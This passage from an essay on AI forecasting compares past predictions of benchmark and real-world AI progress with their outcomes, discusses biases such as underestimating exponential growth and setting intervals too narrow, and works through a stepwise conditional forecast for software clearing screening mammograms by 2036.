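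The tournament offers little help in choosing whom to believe about the next decade. Accuracy on the short-run questions had no clear relation to views about long-run risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so the finding does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad result. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that even the median beat the trend rule.

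The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute suspects that its typical expert still underestimates AI progress.

Extrapolation has also underestimated progress when a new kind of model arrived. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to their capability index using only models released before September 2024, and it came out slightly too low for the following year. They deliberately chose the least favourable cutoff, just before the first reasoning models, so the small error is some evidence for extrapolation, although the forecast covered only one year.

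### One year ahead

Short-range forecasts have improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who took a survey around the start of that year. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exact on two of five benchmarks and far off on only one.

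The table sets some of these forecasts beside their outcomes.

| Forecast | Question | Median or stated forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Same contest | Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Same contest | Accuracy on images altered to fool AI, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too fast |
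| Superforecasters, 2022 | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| Epoch AI's survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Same survey | Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Same survey | Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Same survey | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
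| Same survey | Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Pace of measured progress in 2025 | 100% of scenario | About 65% | Too fast |

These rows are not a random sample, since people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed badly. A larger set looks less one-sided. Prieto (2023) analysed questions about AI that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. His *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* also cites an earlier study of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. The bad underestimates on some famous benchmarks do not show that forecasters underestimate AI in general.

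### Underestimating exponential growth

The classic evidence that people underestimate exponential growth comes from *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), in which the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of an exponentially growing series and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of growth helped.

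Later researchers have found the same error outside the laboratory. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues ran studies in the United States and found that many people thought coronavirus infections were rising in a straight line. People became more willing to support social distancing when the researchers helped them correct this mistake.

The bias is real, but it explains less about AI forecasts than people often assume. It affects people who extend a series by eye. Forecasters can avoid it by plotting the logarithm and using a ruler, and several of the forecasts of slow progress came from professionals who knew how to do this. On MATH, the best score stayed near 7% for a year and then jumped to 50% in one step, so there was no smooth exponential to misread.

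The experiment also doesn't show that any particular quantity will keep growing exponentially. Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the right answer because they had written the series. Some people now make the opposite mistake and predict too much growth. RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's survey, has an estimated maximum score of about 1.8, but some respondents forecast a higher score.

### Intervals that are too narrow

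A forecaster can also be right about the most likely outcome but far too confident in it. Two of the four results in Steinhardt's first contest fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The platform limited how wide an interval people could enter, which partly explains the misses, but the result on the MATH benchmark also surprised forecasters who faced no such limit.

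If forecasters are well calibrated, outcomes exceed their 95th percentile 5% of the time. A year after the 2022 tournament, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that 2024 scores on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that scores on MMLU would. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Steinhardt's median for MATH was almost the same as the experts', but his 95th percentile was higher, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of exceeding it. He attributes this to practice, and says that most novices do not realise how wide a 95% interval has to be.

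Statistical intervals can be too narrow for a different reason. When analysts calculate them from how closely a line fits past data, they leave out the possibility that the trend itself will change. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which such intervals turned out too narrow. Ho and colleagues extend their index to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warn that a slowdown in computing or a speedup from AI research could break the trend, but their interval doesn't account for either.

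Many published forecasts have no uncertainty interval. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, project that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. If the doubling time is as uncertain as METR's original estimate, which ranged from 166 to 240 days, seven years of growth would multiply capability by about 1,600 to 43,000. Even that range holds only if the doubling time stays constant.

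Forecasters can correct for underestimating exponential growth by plotting the data on a logarithmic scale and basing their central forecast on the trend. To correct for overconfidence, they can check how far similar forecasts have missed in the past and use those errors to set the range around that forecast. Without the second correction, the forecast will still be too confident.

### Do tests and the real world surprise people in opposite directions?

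One appealing summary of the record is that people expect too little progress on benchmarks and too much in practice. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but become useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists fits this pattern, since AI matched doctors on single findings well before his deadline but radiologists kept their jobs.

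The survey for 2025 fits only partly. Respondents overestimated public concern about AI roughly threefold but underestimated the revenue of three AI companies by nearly half. Some of the revenue miss is due to the out-of-date starting figure the survey gave them. But even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the top of the range that many of them had in mind, would have given only $19.2 billion. They gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. They were too optimistic about benchmark performance on software bugs.

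These errors may have more to do with what an outcome depends on than with whether it counts as "real-world". Revenue can grow as fast as individual customers decide to pay, but changing who reads a scan requires a regulator, an insurer and a hospital to agree. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were also far too optimistic about technologies that require large physical plants. The experts' median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but it removed 0.01 million. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50.

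This hypothesis rests on a handful of questions, and the people who forecast benchmark scores were mostly not the ones who forecast the end of radiology. For medicine, it suggests that patients' own use of chatbots will grow quickly, while change will be slow wherever an institution has to give permission.

### Forecasts for medicine with a date

Several public forecasts about medical AI have target dates within the next two decades. The forecasters have various reasons to want to be right, or to be believed.

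| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Interest | A fair way to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | Robots will outperform human surgeons | January 2029 | His company Tesla is developing humanoid robots | Randomised comparisons of complications in common operations |
| Curtis Langlotz, 2025 | AI could cut the hours radiologists need by 33% (range 14% to 49%) | 2030 | A radiologist who works on AI | Measured hours per scan across many hospitals |
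| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Deep learning will match radiologists | 2033 to 2038 | His reputation, after the failed forecast of 2016 | A test on all common types of scan at outside hospitals |
| Bill Gates, February 2025 | Great medical advice will be free and commonplace | February 2035 | He co-founded Microsoft, which develops medical AI | Accuracy of free services with real patients, and how many people use them |
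| Vinod Khosla, 2019 | Data science will do more for medicine than all the biological sciences combined | 2034 to 2044 | He invests in health technology | No agreed measure exists |

A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to ask for terms that others can check, but it does not make the forecast false. Doctors who expect to keep their work have a financial interest too. Only Langlotz gave a range for the size of the effect, and none of the five, as reported, gave a probability. So if January 2029 passes without such robots, nobody will be able to say whether Musk was overconfident or just unlucky, although his confident wording suggests he was overconfident.

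Sceptics' predictions are even harder to score, because those who say that AI will never replace doctors have named no date and no result that would count against them. A sceptic could make a scorable forecast by giving, for example, a 95% chance that no American hospital will let software issue final reports on chest X-rays by 2032.

### A ten-year forecast for one medical task

Suppose the forecast is that, by the end of 2036, software alone will clear at least a quarter of screening mammograms in the United States as normal, without a radiologist looking at them. The head of New York's public hospitals has already proposed doing this, and a survey of screening centres could settle whether the forecast came true.

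The forecast comes true only if four steps succeed. Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. The inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The trend holds long enough for software to match radiologists at clearing normal scans, in tests at several outside hospitals | 85% | 85% |
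| The result carries over to clinics, and a randomised trial finds no more missed cancers than with radiologists | 60% | 51% |
| Regulators approve the practice and insurers pay for it | 50% | 26% |
| Screening centres use it for at least a quarter of mammograms by the deadline | 40% | 10% |

The first figure is high because this task needs little further progress, so the forecast would hold even if a slowdown made a forecast about general diagnosis wrong. The second is lower because computer-aided mammography did well in trials in the 1990s and then failed in ordinary clinics, although the Swedish MASAI trial gives some reason for hope. The third reflects Medicare's rule that a physician must do the final read.

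The fourth is limited by how long trials and adoption take. The MASAI trial took about five years to report the cancers found between screening rounds. If a trial of software working alone began in 2028 and took as long, it would report in 2033, leaving three years for approval, payment and use. Even with extra payment, the earlier mammography software took about 12 years after approval to be used on three-quarters of mammograms.

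Changing one input at a time shows where the disagreement matters most.

| Input | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 60%, giving 7% | 95%, giving 11% |
| Carries over to clinics | 40%, giving 7% | 80%, giving 14% |
| Approval and payment | 25%, giving 5% | 75%, giving 15% |
| Adoption | 20%, giving 5% | 70%, giving 18% |
| All four together | 1% | 40% |

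Even complete certainty that the trend will hold would raise the result only from 10% to 12%. Learning that Medicare was about to change its rule would raise it more. The trend matters more to the estimated probability that software will be able to do the task safely, which is the 51% in the second row.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Approval, for example, is much more likely after a successful trial than without one. Suppose the chance is 50% with a successful trial and 4% without. Before anyone knows the trial's result, the chance of approval is about 27%. A forecaster who put that figure into the third row would get about 6% instead of 10%, because they would have counted the risk of a failed trial twice.

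Multiplying the probabilities of many steps also gives too low a forecast if the outcome can happen without some of them. Hospitals adopted the earlier mammography software before anyone knew whether it helped in practice, and they could do so again. With the 4% chance of approval without a successful trial and the same 40% chance of adoption, this route adds a little under one percentage point.

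The forecast should change over time. If no trial of software working alone has begun enrolling women by the end of 2031, a trial as long as MASAI could not report before the deadline. Almost all of the remaining probability would then come from the chance that hospitals adopt the software without such a trial's results.
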